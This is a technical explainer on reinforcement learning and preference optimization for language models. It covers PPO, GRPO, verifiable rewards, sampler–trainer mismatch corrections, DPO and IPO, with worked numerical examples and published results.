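To update the policy, a program needs the gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction in which to change the parameters so that the reward rises fastest. It can't get this by differentiating the reward model's score, because the score depends on the parameters only through a random choice of tokens. The policy gradient method avoids the problem. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all answers. Treating R as fixed, its gradient is

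Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

because the gradient of a logarithm, ∇log π, equals ∇π / π. The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the policy, so a program can estimate it by sampling some answers, multiplying each one's ∇log π by its reward, and averaging the results. SFT also follows ∇log π, but for answers that someone else wrote, and it gives all of them the same weight.

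The same algebra shows that subtracting a baseline, meaning the same number from every reward, leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all answers add up to one, so the average of ∇log π is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. The baseline does reduce the noise in the updates. If the scores in the example were 10, 11 and 12, each update would strongly raise the probability of the sampled answer, even the worst one, and the differences between answers would emerge only after many samples. With a baseline near the average, sampling a bad answer lowers its probability straight away.

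Suppose the policy in the example has one adjustable number per answer and starts at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The penalty is zero because the policy still equals the reference model. The average score is 0.5, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A single exact update with a learning rate of 1 changes the probabilities to about (0.49, 0.38, 0.13) and raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.64.

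### PPO: reusing answers without moving too far

Sampling answers is slow, so it is wasteful to use each batch for a single update. But after the first update the answers come from a slightly older policy, and further updates can push the policy much too far on the strength of outdated data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed for robots and games, limits this. For each token, it computes the ratio of the probability under the current policy to the probability under the policy that wrote the answer. It then maximises the average of

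min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where clip forces the ratio into the given range. With ε at 0.2, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and its probability has already risen by 30%. PPO clips the ratio from 1.3 to 1.2. Raising the probability further no longer increases the objective, so the gradient for this token is zero.

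| Advantage | Ratio | Without clipping | With clipping | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No further push |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Push up |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No further push |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Push down |

Because PPO takes the minimum, clipping stops only changes that have already gone far enough in the intended direction. If a good token has become less likely, or a bad one more likely, PPO still corrects it.

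Schulman and colleagues compared several versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random. These figures are a weak guide to language models because the networks were tiny. OpenAI also reused its data very little when training InstructGPT, splitting each batch into eight parts and making one small update with each.

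PPO also has to estimate how much each token contributed to the reward. For this it trains a value network, usually another language model, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the answer so far. Suppose the network predicts 1.0 at the start of an answer and 0.4 after the policy writes a mistaken step, and the finished answer gets 0.3. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the program could set the advantage of the mistaken step to the change in the prediction, 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. Or it could use the final reward, which gives 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7. The first estimate is less noisy, but it relies on a second prediction that may be wrong. PPO usually blends the two using generalised advantage estimation, in which a setting λ between 0 and 1 determines how much weight later results get.

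RLHF with PPO therefore needs four models. For the largest version of InstructGPT, they were as follows.

| Model | Job | Updated during this stage? | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes | 175 billion |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No | 175 billion |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | No | 6 billion |
| Value network | Predicts the reward from a partial answer | Yes | 6 billion |

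### GRPO: comparing answers to the same prompt

The value network is often about as large as the policy, so it takes up a lot of memory and computing time. It is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token while the reward model gives a score only at the end. For these reasons the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline:

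advantage = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers get scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is √(2/4) = 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The best answer becomes more likely, the worst becomes less likely, and the two average ones have no effect. The rest of the update uses PPO's ratio and clipping.

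GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. For each token it computes ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. This quantity is never negative, and its average over tokens drawn from the policy is the KL divergence. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, ρ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.19 before it is multiplied by β.

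Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0. When all the answers are about equally good, this magnifies small differences between their scores, even if those differences are only errors of the reward model. If all the scores are identical, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only the KL penalty.

DeepSeek tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter maths model, using about 144,000 questions, 64 answers per question and a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese test that was not a source of training questions. In experiments with a smaller model, scoring each step of the reasoning worked better than scoring only the whole answer.

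In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. The paper concludes that it seemed to make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, without adding fundamental abilities. This may be because the prompts all came from the SFT data and the answers from ordinary sampling, so training rarely included anything new.

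### Rewards from a check

The policy gradient uses only the value of the reward, so the reward doesn't have to come from a model. A program can compare the final number in a maths problem with the known answer, or run tests on code. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It became prominent with DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, and *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a dominant way of improving reasoning.

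The procedure stays the same. If one of four sampled answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others an advantage of −0.58. When the policy gets every answer right or every answer wrong, the advantages are zero, so developers need problems that the policy solves only some of the time.

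An automatic check takes less compute to run than a reward model and has no learned bias toward long or flattering answers. But it works only where a program can verify success, which excludes most advice and most writing. A check on only the final number also gives full reward to an answer reached by faulty reasoning. Developers therefore still need reward models or AI judges for many tasks.

### From summaries to assistants

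*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between pairs of short clips, with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. OpenAI then applied the approach to text. The most influential early result came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and used PPO to train policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers judged the results by comparing each model's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts.

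Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, reached 43%. The trained policies also wrote longer summaries, which labellers tended to prefer. Correcting for length lowered their preference scores by about 5 percentage points, but the larger policy still won about 65% of the time. Without further training, it also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on them.

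The experiment does not show that comparisons are a better use of money than demonstrations. The training data took thousands of hours of labelling, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations as a baseline.

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the range of requests made by OpenAI's customers. Labellers preferred its smallest version to the much larger GPT-3, but that result combines the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. The effect of reinforcement learning is better measured by comparing InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that had gone through SFT but not reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

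Training also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. The table shows results for 175-billion-parameter models prompted without worked examples. The last column shows the version OpenAI named InstructGPT.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
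| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

To reduce these losses, OpenAI mixed pretraining into the PPO updates, so the policy was also trained to predict the next token in GPT-3's original training text. OpenAI used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning answers. This recovered much of the loss in reading comprehension and translation, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. It did little for DROP, where the SFT model had already scored almost as low as the PPO model. In a test on the smallest model, the researchers tried to keep the policy closer to the reference model by raising β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, but the losses remained and the reward fell sharply.

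Anthropic found less of a trade-off. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters without mixing in pretraining text. Their small models got worse on standard benchmarks, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and performed as well as before when it included them. Some of their benchmarks differed from OpenAI's, so the two results don't directly conflict.

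Their main innovation was to repeat the whole process roughly every week. They deployed their latest policies to crowd workers, collected new comparisons between those policies' answers, and trained new reward models and policies on the enlarged dataset. Very good answers were scarce in the original comparisons, and the researchers wanted more data on them so that the reward model could learn to tell them apart. To check that the benefit did not come just from more data, they trained one policy on 44,000 of the original comparisons and another on 44,000 drawn equally from three stages of data collection. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy.

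Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Doubling the gain therefore took about four times the divergence. They attribute this to the fact that a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to its size, whereas the KL divergence grows with its square. The same pattern appears in the three-answer example, where the update above raised the expected score by 0.14 and produced a KL divergence of 0.025. Half that step raises the score by 0.07 and produces a divergence of 0.006.

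Because this pattern held for so long, most of training seems to stay fairly close to the starting model. Bai and colleagues speculate that in this range reinforcement learning mostly concentrates the policy on behaviour it already had, which would fit DeepSeek's later finding about majority votes. They set the penalty coefficient β to only 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### Why use reinforcement learning?

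One argument for reinforcement learning is that it trains on the model's own mistakes, which demonstrations do not address. The policy makes these mistakes during training and gets a negative advantage for them. As it improves, old errors disappear from its samples and training focuses on those that remain. In experiments on a smaller model, GRPO beat a method that also sampled fresh answers but reinforced all the correct ones equally and ignored the wrong ones. However, GRPO used a learned reward model while the other method used a simple check, so the penalty for wrong answers may not explain the whole difference. Whether the answers need to be fresh is also disputed.

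The method also accepts any reward that a developer can compute, whether it comes from a model of human preferences, an AI judge, a rubric, a test suite or a weighted mixture of these. The reward doesn't need to be differentiable. Developers can also generate new prompts, since these need no labels. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their dataset and had a language model write another 369,000. The policy learned about as efficiently from the artificial prompts as from the human ones.

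With enough prompts and a reward that remains reliable, developers can use more computing power to give a model more practice. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning for R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, a model that the company Reflection released in October 2026, it took over 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining. These figures overstate how much calculation reinforcement learning required relative to pretraining, because processors do less work per hour when they generate text. Developers would be unlikely to use this much computing power if the gains had stopped early, though that does not prove that the method is efficient.

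### What it costs

Even the simplest version of reinforcement learning here samples responses from one model, scores them with another model or a check, and usually compares their probabilities with those from a third. PPO's value network adds a fourth model. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation policy took about 320 GPU-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, the PPO stage used about twelve times as much computation as SFT, though both used little compared with pretraining.

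Sampling takes much of the training time because a model has to write a new answer one token at a time, whereas it can process all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel. GRPO saves memory by doing without a value network, but it has to sample a group of answers for each prompt. Sampling takes even longer for agents, which act over many steps. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) notes that some coding tasks end within minutes while others in the same run last hours or even days. If every processor waits for the slowest task, most of them sit idle.

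There are also many settings to choose, which for InstructGPT included β, the clipping limit, the batch size, the amount of pretraining text, separate learning rates for the policy and the value network, and the number of times to reuse each answer. Poor choices can ruin a run. OpenAI found that training 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable, which made them less suitable as a starting point for the value network. Anthropic stopped some runs early when they became unstable, particularly those with small models. Lambert describes reinforcement learning at the leading laboratories as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and speed.

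### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Much of the work on the algorithm in 2025 and 2026 concerns one source of instability, a mismatch between the probabilities computed during sampling and during training. To save time, developers sample answers with an inference engine, software built for fast text generation, and compute the updates with a separate training engine. Both engines load the same parameters, but their probabilities differ slightly because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of operations. Marek and Ryabinin note that in one 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2.

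The gap is usually tiny. But *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that for a few extreme tokens the two probabilities can differ by as much as 1.0, with one engine assigning a token a probability of 1 and the other assigning it 0. Yu and colleagues explain that the problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models because these models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a small rounding difference can change which ones they use. Developers widen the gap when they sample with compressed parameters for speed, or let slow tasks finish on an older version of the policy.

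A mismatch between the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities matters because the policy gradient formula assumes that the answers come from the policy being updated. Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives the first 0.6. Every answer gets a reward of 1, so the average update should be zero. But the first token gets a push of 0.5 each time the sampler picks it and −0.5 each time it picks the other, which averages 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The trainer's probability therefore moves towards the sampler's. When the program copies the new parameters to the sampler, rounding pushes the sampler's probability up again, and the error keeps growing. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift. GRPO's baseline reduces drift but does not remove it, because the advantages average zero over a whole group of answers, not at each point within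 an answer.

The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. In the example, the weights are 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the average push returns to zero. But the weight becomes enormous when the sampler picks a token that has a very low probability under the sampler but not under the trainer. On one mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact correction raised their upper bound on the noise in the update more than twentyfold. Developers therefore cap large weights or discard their tokens, which brings back some of the drift. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that such corrections sometimes only postponed the collapse of training, and proposed adjusting the learning rate over time instead.

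Yu and colleagues made the cap depend on the trainer's confidence. The same disagreement between the engines changes the weight a lot for an unlikely token and very little for a likely one, so a fixed cap mostly affects unlikely tokens. Their cap is 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token and λ is a setting unrelated to PPO's λ. With λ at 1, the weight can reach 1.9 when p is 0.1 but only 1.1 when p is 0.9. On each of three mixture-of-experts models, this cap gave the highest average accuracy across five maths benchmarks of the corrections they tested. Other developers reduce the disagreement itself by using a more precise number format or making both engines choose the same subnetworks.

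Marek and Ryabinin instead use score centering. At each token, they calculate the average push that the sampler's probabilities would produce under a constant reward, and subtract it. In the two-token example, subtracting 0.1 removes the drift without any large weights. Storing the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary would take too much space, so they keep only the 128 largest and approximate the rest. In tests on models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters and compressed samplers, score centering worked at least as well as importance sampling, and its advantage grew with compression. When the answers came from an outdated policy, combining the two methods worked better than importance sampling alone. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) adds a KL penalty for each token, measured from the sampler's policy instead of the original reference model.

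It is less clear how much these corrections help in ordinary runs. Marek and Ryabinin had trouble finding realistic settings in which the best methods differed measurably within a few GPU-hours. With mild compression, a 30-billion-parameter model trained stably for 800 steps without any correction and performed just as well. They attribute this to drift building up slowly, so the corrections should matter most in long runs.

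## DPO: training on comparisons without a reward model

Reinforcement learning against a reward model involves two training stages, several large models and a lot of sampling. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed how DPO can optimize the same objective with one loss function computed on the preference pairs, without generating text during training. The derivation starts from the best possible policy for that objective.

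### The best policy for a given reward

The objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, is the average of r − β log(π/πref) over answers from the policy. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

log[π(y | x) / πref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β = log[π(y | x) / (πref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, except that the values of that expression do not add up to one over all possible answers. Their sum is

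Z(x) = Σ πref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing each value by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = πref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Researchers knew this formula before DPO.

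In the three-answer example, the calculation runs as follows.

| Answer | Score | Reference probability | × exp(score) | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The products in the fourth column add up to Z = 2.15, and dividing them by Z gives the fifth column. At β = 1, B is the most likely answer even though C has a higher score, because the reference model rarely gives C. The objective reaches 0.77, slightly more than the 0.76 of the moderate policy (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) considered earlier. At β = 0.5, the rewards count for more, and C gets two thirds of the probability.

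We can compute the best policy by hand when there are only three answers, but for a real model Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens, and each would need a score. RLHF uses reinforcement learning to approach the best policy without computing this sum.

### Working backwards to the reward

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

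r(x, y) = β × log[π*(y | x) / πref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, which measures how much more likely an answer is under the policy than under the reference model. The second is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. When the formula replaces the two rewards in that model, the Z terms cancel:

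P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log[π*(y₁ | x) / πref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π*(y₂ | x) / πref(y₂ | x)])

The example confirms this. At β = 1, the implicit reward of B is log(0.38/0.3) = 0.23 and that of A is log(0.28/0.6) = −0.77 (using unrounded probabilities). They differ by 1, as do their true scores. The implicit reward of C is 1.23. All three implicit rewards are lower than the true scores by log Z, which is 0.77.

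The last step treats the trainable policy π as if it were π* and fits it to the judges' choices. The loss for one preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice:

L = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / πref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / πref(rejected)])

This is the reward model's loss with implicit rewards in place of the scores, which is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

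Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing rewards this way does not restrict which preferences DPO can learn, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. For any reward function, there is a policy whose implicit rewards differ from it only by a constant for each prompt, which makes no difference here or for a reward model. They also derived a version for rankings of more than two answers, though developers use it far less, as Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Whether the derivation makes DPO equivalent to RLHF in practice is a separate dispute.

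### What an update does

The gradient of the loss shows how training changes the policy. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

−β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

Training moves against this gradient, so the term in brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of the brackets is the same weight as in reward model training, but computed from implicit rewards, so pairs ranked in the wrong order again count for more. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero, every pair has a weight of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

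Suppose a judge prefers B to A. With one adjustable number per answer, β = 1 and a learning rate of 1, a single update changes the policy from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.38, 0.52, 0.10). The gap between the implicit rewards grows from 0 to 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. If 73% of judges prefer B to A, the average update is now zero, because a gap of 1 already corresponds to that split. With enough comparisons among all three answers, the policy converges to (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), the optimum from the table, without using a score or Z at any step.

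The weight also prevents runaway updates. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. A log-probability can fall without limit, so this method keeps pushing rejected answers down. When asked to summarize Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated "when when when" instead. DPO's push weakens once the gap between the chosen and rejected answers is wide. But its loss depends only on that gap, so the chosen answer can still lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. This effect is called likelihood displacement.

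A smaller β requires a larger change in the policy for the same implicit reward gap. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1 means that the chosen answer has become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the rejected one. For long answers, the change per token is small. If the whole change fell on one answer of 200 tokens, each token's probability would change by about 5% on average.

### The original experiments

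Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters.

In the first test, the researchers trained GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, paired those for each opening in every possible way to get 150,000 pairs, and used the classifier to label the more positive continuation in each pair. Because the true reward was known, they could plot how much reward each method gained at a given KL divergence without a human or AI judge. Across 22 training runs covering all the methods with different settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence. This held even when PPO received the classifier's own scores instead of those of a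 learned reward model, so PPO's weakness in this test was in the optimisation.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time. Both figures are for a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. With more random sampling, PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

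To check GPT-4's judgement, the researchers recruited volunteers from Stanford, mostly students, to compare the two methods' summaries. The volunteers preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when the instructions asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time when they did not, so the winner depended on the wording. Rafailov and colleagues used the wording that asked for concision in their main results because it matched the volunteers better. With that wording, GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer 67% of the time, about as often as two volunteers agreed with each other (65%).

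The third task, single-turn dialogue, used Pythia-2.8B trained on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. GPT-4 compared each new answer with the one people had chosen in the dataset. DPO was the only method that improved on the chosen answers and needed little enough computation for ordinary use. It did at least as well as best-of-N sampling with 128 answers.

This task had no proper comparison with PPO. The researchers found a public model trained with PPO on the same data, but they could not get it to beat the base Pythia model, so they used the best-of-128 results as a rough substitute. GPT-4, the judge, also made mistakes. In one example, the DPO model was asked for 7 plus 2, correctly answered nine, and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the dataset's chosen answer, 11, and called it accurate.

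The experiments show that DPO can learn from real human comparisons. They are weaker evidence that DPO beats PPO, because the models were small and PPO is sensitive to its settings.

### How the method spread

The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but few people used the method successfully until that autumn. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF at the time, and that most open assistants had only been trained with SFT. Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, credits these models with the change.

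In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at the company Hugging Face fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. The project used no human labels, and a typical training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

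The model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates answers in short conversations from 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat, which had ten times as many parameters and was trained with RLHF on human comparisons, scored 6.86. Tunstall and colleagues also tested what each training stage contributed, using one pass over the data for each stage. Their other benchmark, AlpacaEval, measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

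| Training of Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Without SFT, the model did not learn the chat template and filled its answers with role markers. A second round of SFT on the chosen answers lowered the scores, while DPO on the same dataset raised the MT-Bench score. This suggests that the rejected answers contained useful information. The gain on AlpacaEval was within the margin of error after one pass of DPO, but the final model had three passes and reached 90.6%.

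The comparison with Llama 2 Chat makes DPO look better than it should, since Mistral-7B was a newer and stronger base model for its size. GPT-4 scored the training data and also judged the results. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own output. They did not test safety.

It was still unclear whether DPO would work on large models. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the Zephyr settings to run DPO on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters that had already been through SFT. They call the largest, Tülu 2+DPO 70B, the first stable demonstration of DPO at that scale. The table shows scores before and after DPO.

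| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

DPO improved open-ended answers on AlpacaEval at every model size and hardly changed performance on knowledge or maths. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from longer answers, because the 70B model's answers grew by 40% and AI judges tend to favour long ones. Performance on TydiQA fell severely. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to training data that was almost entirely in English, and expect that adding other languages would help.

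The important result for other developers was that one set of published settings worked for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, without the engineering that PPO needs. The 70B run took about a week on a 512-core TPU system.

### Running DPO

In each training step, the program takes a batch of preference pairs and computes the log-probability of both answers in each pair under the policy and under the reference model. It then uses these four numbers per pair to compute the loss and updates the policy. The loss takes about four lines of code.

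DPO needs a very low learning rate. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.000001 by default, and the Zephyr and Tülu 2 teams used half that. Zephyr's SFT stage had a peak learning rate of 0.00002, forty times the rate in its DPO stage. Lambert says the first successful models came some time after the DPO paper partly because people had to find these surprisingly low values.

The reference model and the dataset do not change during training, so the reference model's log-probabilities need to be computed only once. A developer can run the reference model over all the pairs before training, store two log-probabilities per pair, and remove it from memory. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half compared with keeping both models loaded.

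The best reference model is the one that produced the answers in the dataset. If that model is unavailable, as it can be with a public dataset, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference, as they did for the dialogue task. This makes the reference model more likely to produce answers like those in the dataset.

The main remaining setting is β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most experiments and 0.5 for summaries, with almost no tuning, and Zephyr also used 0.1. As in RLHF, β controls drift from the reference model. Reinforcement learning measures this drift on answers the policy generates during training, and some programs adjust the penalty as the run proceeds. DPO never samples from the policy, so it does not measure the drift this way. Lambert describes the KL distance in DPO as static, because the dataset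 and β fix the training target in advance. This makes β easier to tune than in reinforcement learning, but the best value still depends on the model and the data.

### The case for DPO

The reward model is only a means of getting a good policy, and fitting it to the comparisons adds no information about what people prefer. RLHF first approximates the comparisons with a reward model, then approximates the best policy for that model through noisy sampling. DPO fits the policy to the comparisons in one step, which avoids the second approximation. In the film review experiment, PPO fell short even with perfect rewards, which suggests that the second approximation matters.

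Training is also more predictable with DPO. It computes the gradient for each pair exactly, whereas a policy gradient is an estimate from a few sampled answers. Rafailov and colleagues trace part of PPO's instability to the term β log Z(x). This term would serve as a baseline, but PPO has to estimate it with a value network. DPO's implicit reward already has the term subtracted, so DPO needs neither a separate baseline nor a value network.

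DPO also requires only modest resources because it trains one model on a fixed dataset, without PPO's extra models and sampling. With a small model, a developer can test a change to the data by repeating the run within hours. Lambert considers this lower barrier to experiments the most important effect of DPO. Among large companies, Meta used DPO for Llama 3 Instruct, and Nvidia used DPO or a variant for Nemotron-4 340B.

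The case for DPO depends on having comparisons that cover the behaviour the developer cares about. RLHF can also train on prompts without labels by scoring the policy's answers with its reward model, but basic DPO cannot. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could label new answers with its own implicit rewards. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent the underlying preferences well. They say a separate reward model may be better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions about preferences are wrong.

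### IPO: a limit on the gap

Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023, changing DPO's loss to address overfitting. Most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, so the preferred answer wins every recorded comparison. DPO can then always lower its loss by raising that answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and the rejected answer's probability heads towards zero whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that a separately trained reward model provides some protection against this, and that DPO loses that protection by removing the reward model.

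IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

L = (log[π(chosen) / πref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / πref(rejected)] − 1/(2τ))²

Here τ has the role of β. With τ = 0.1, the target for the gap is 5. A gap of 8 gives the same loss as a gap of 2, so training reduces a gap that exceeds the target. If judges split 73 to 27, the best gap is smaller, (0.73 − 0.27) × 5 = 2.3.

IPO derives its loss by maximising a different objective, the probability of winning a comparison against a fixed policy minus a KL penalty. This objective does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Under Bradley–Terry, an increase in the win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the score, which can justify a large move away from the reference model. Under IPO's objective, the same increase adds only 0.009.

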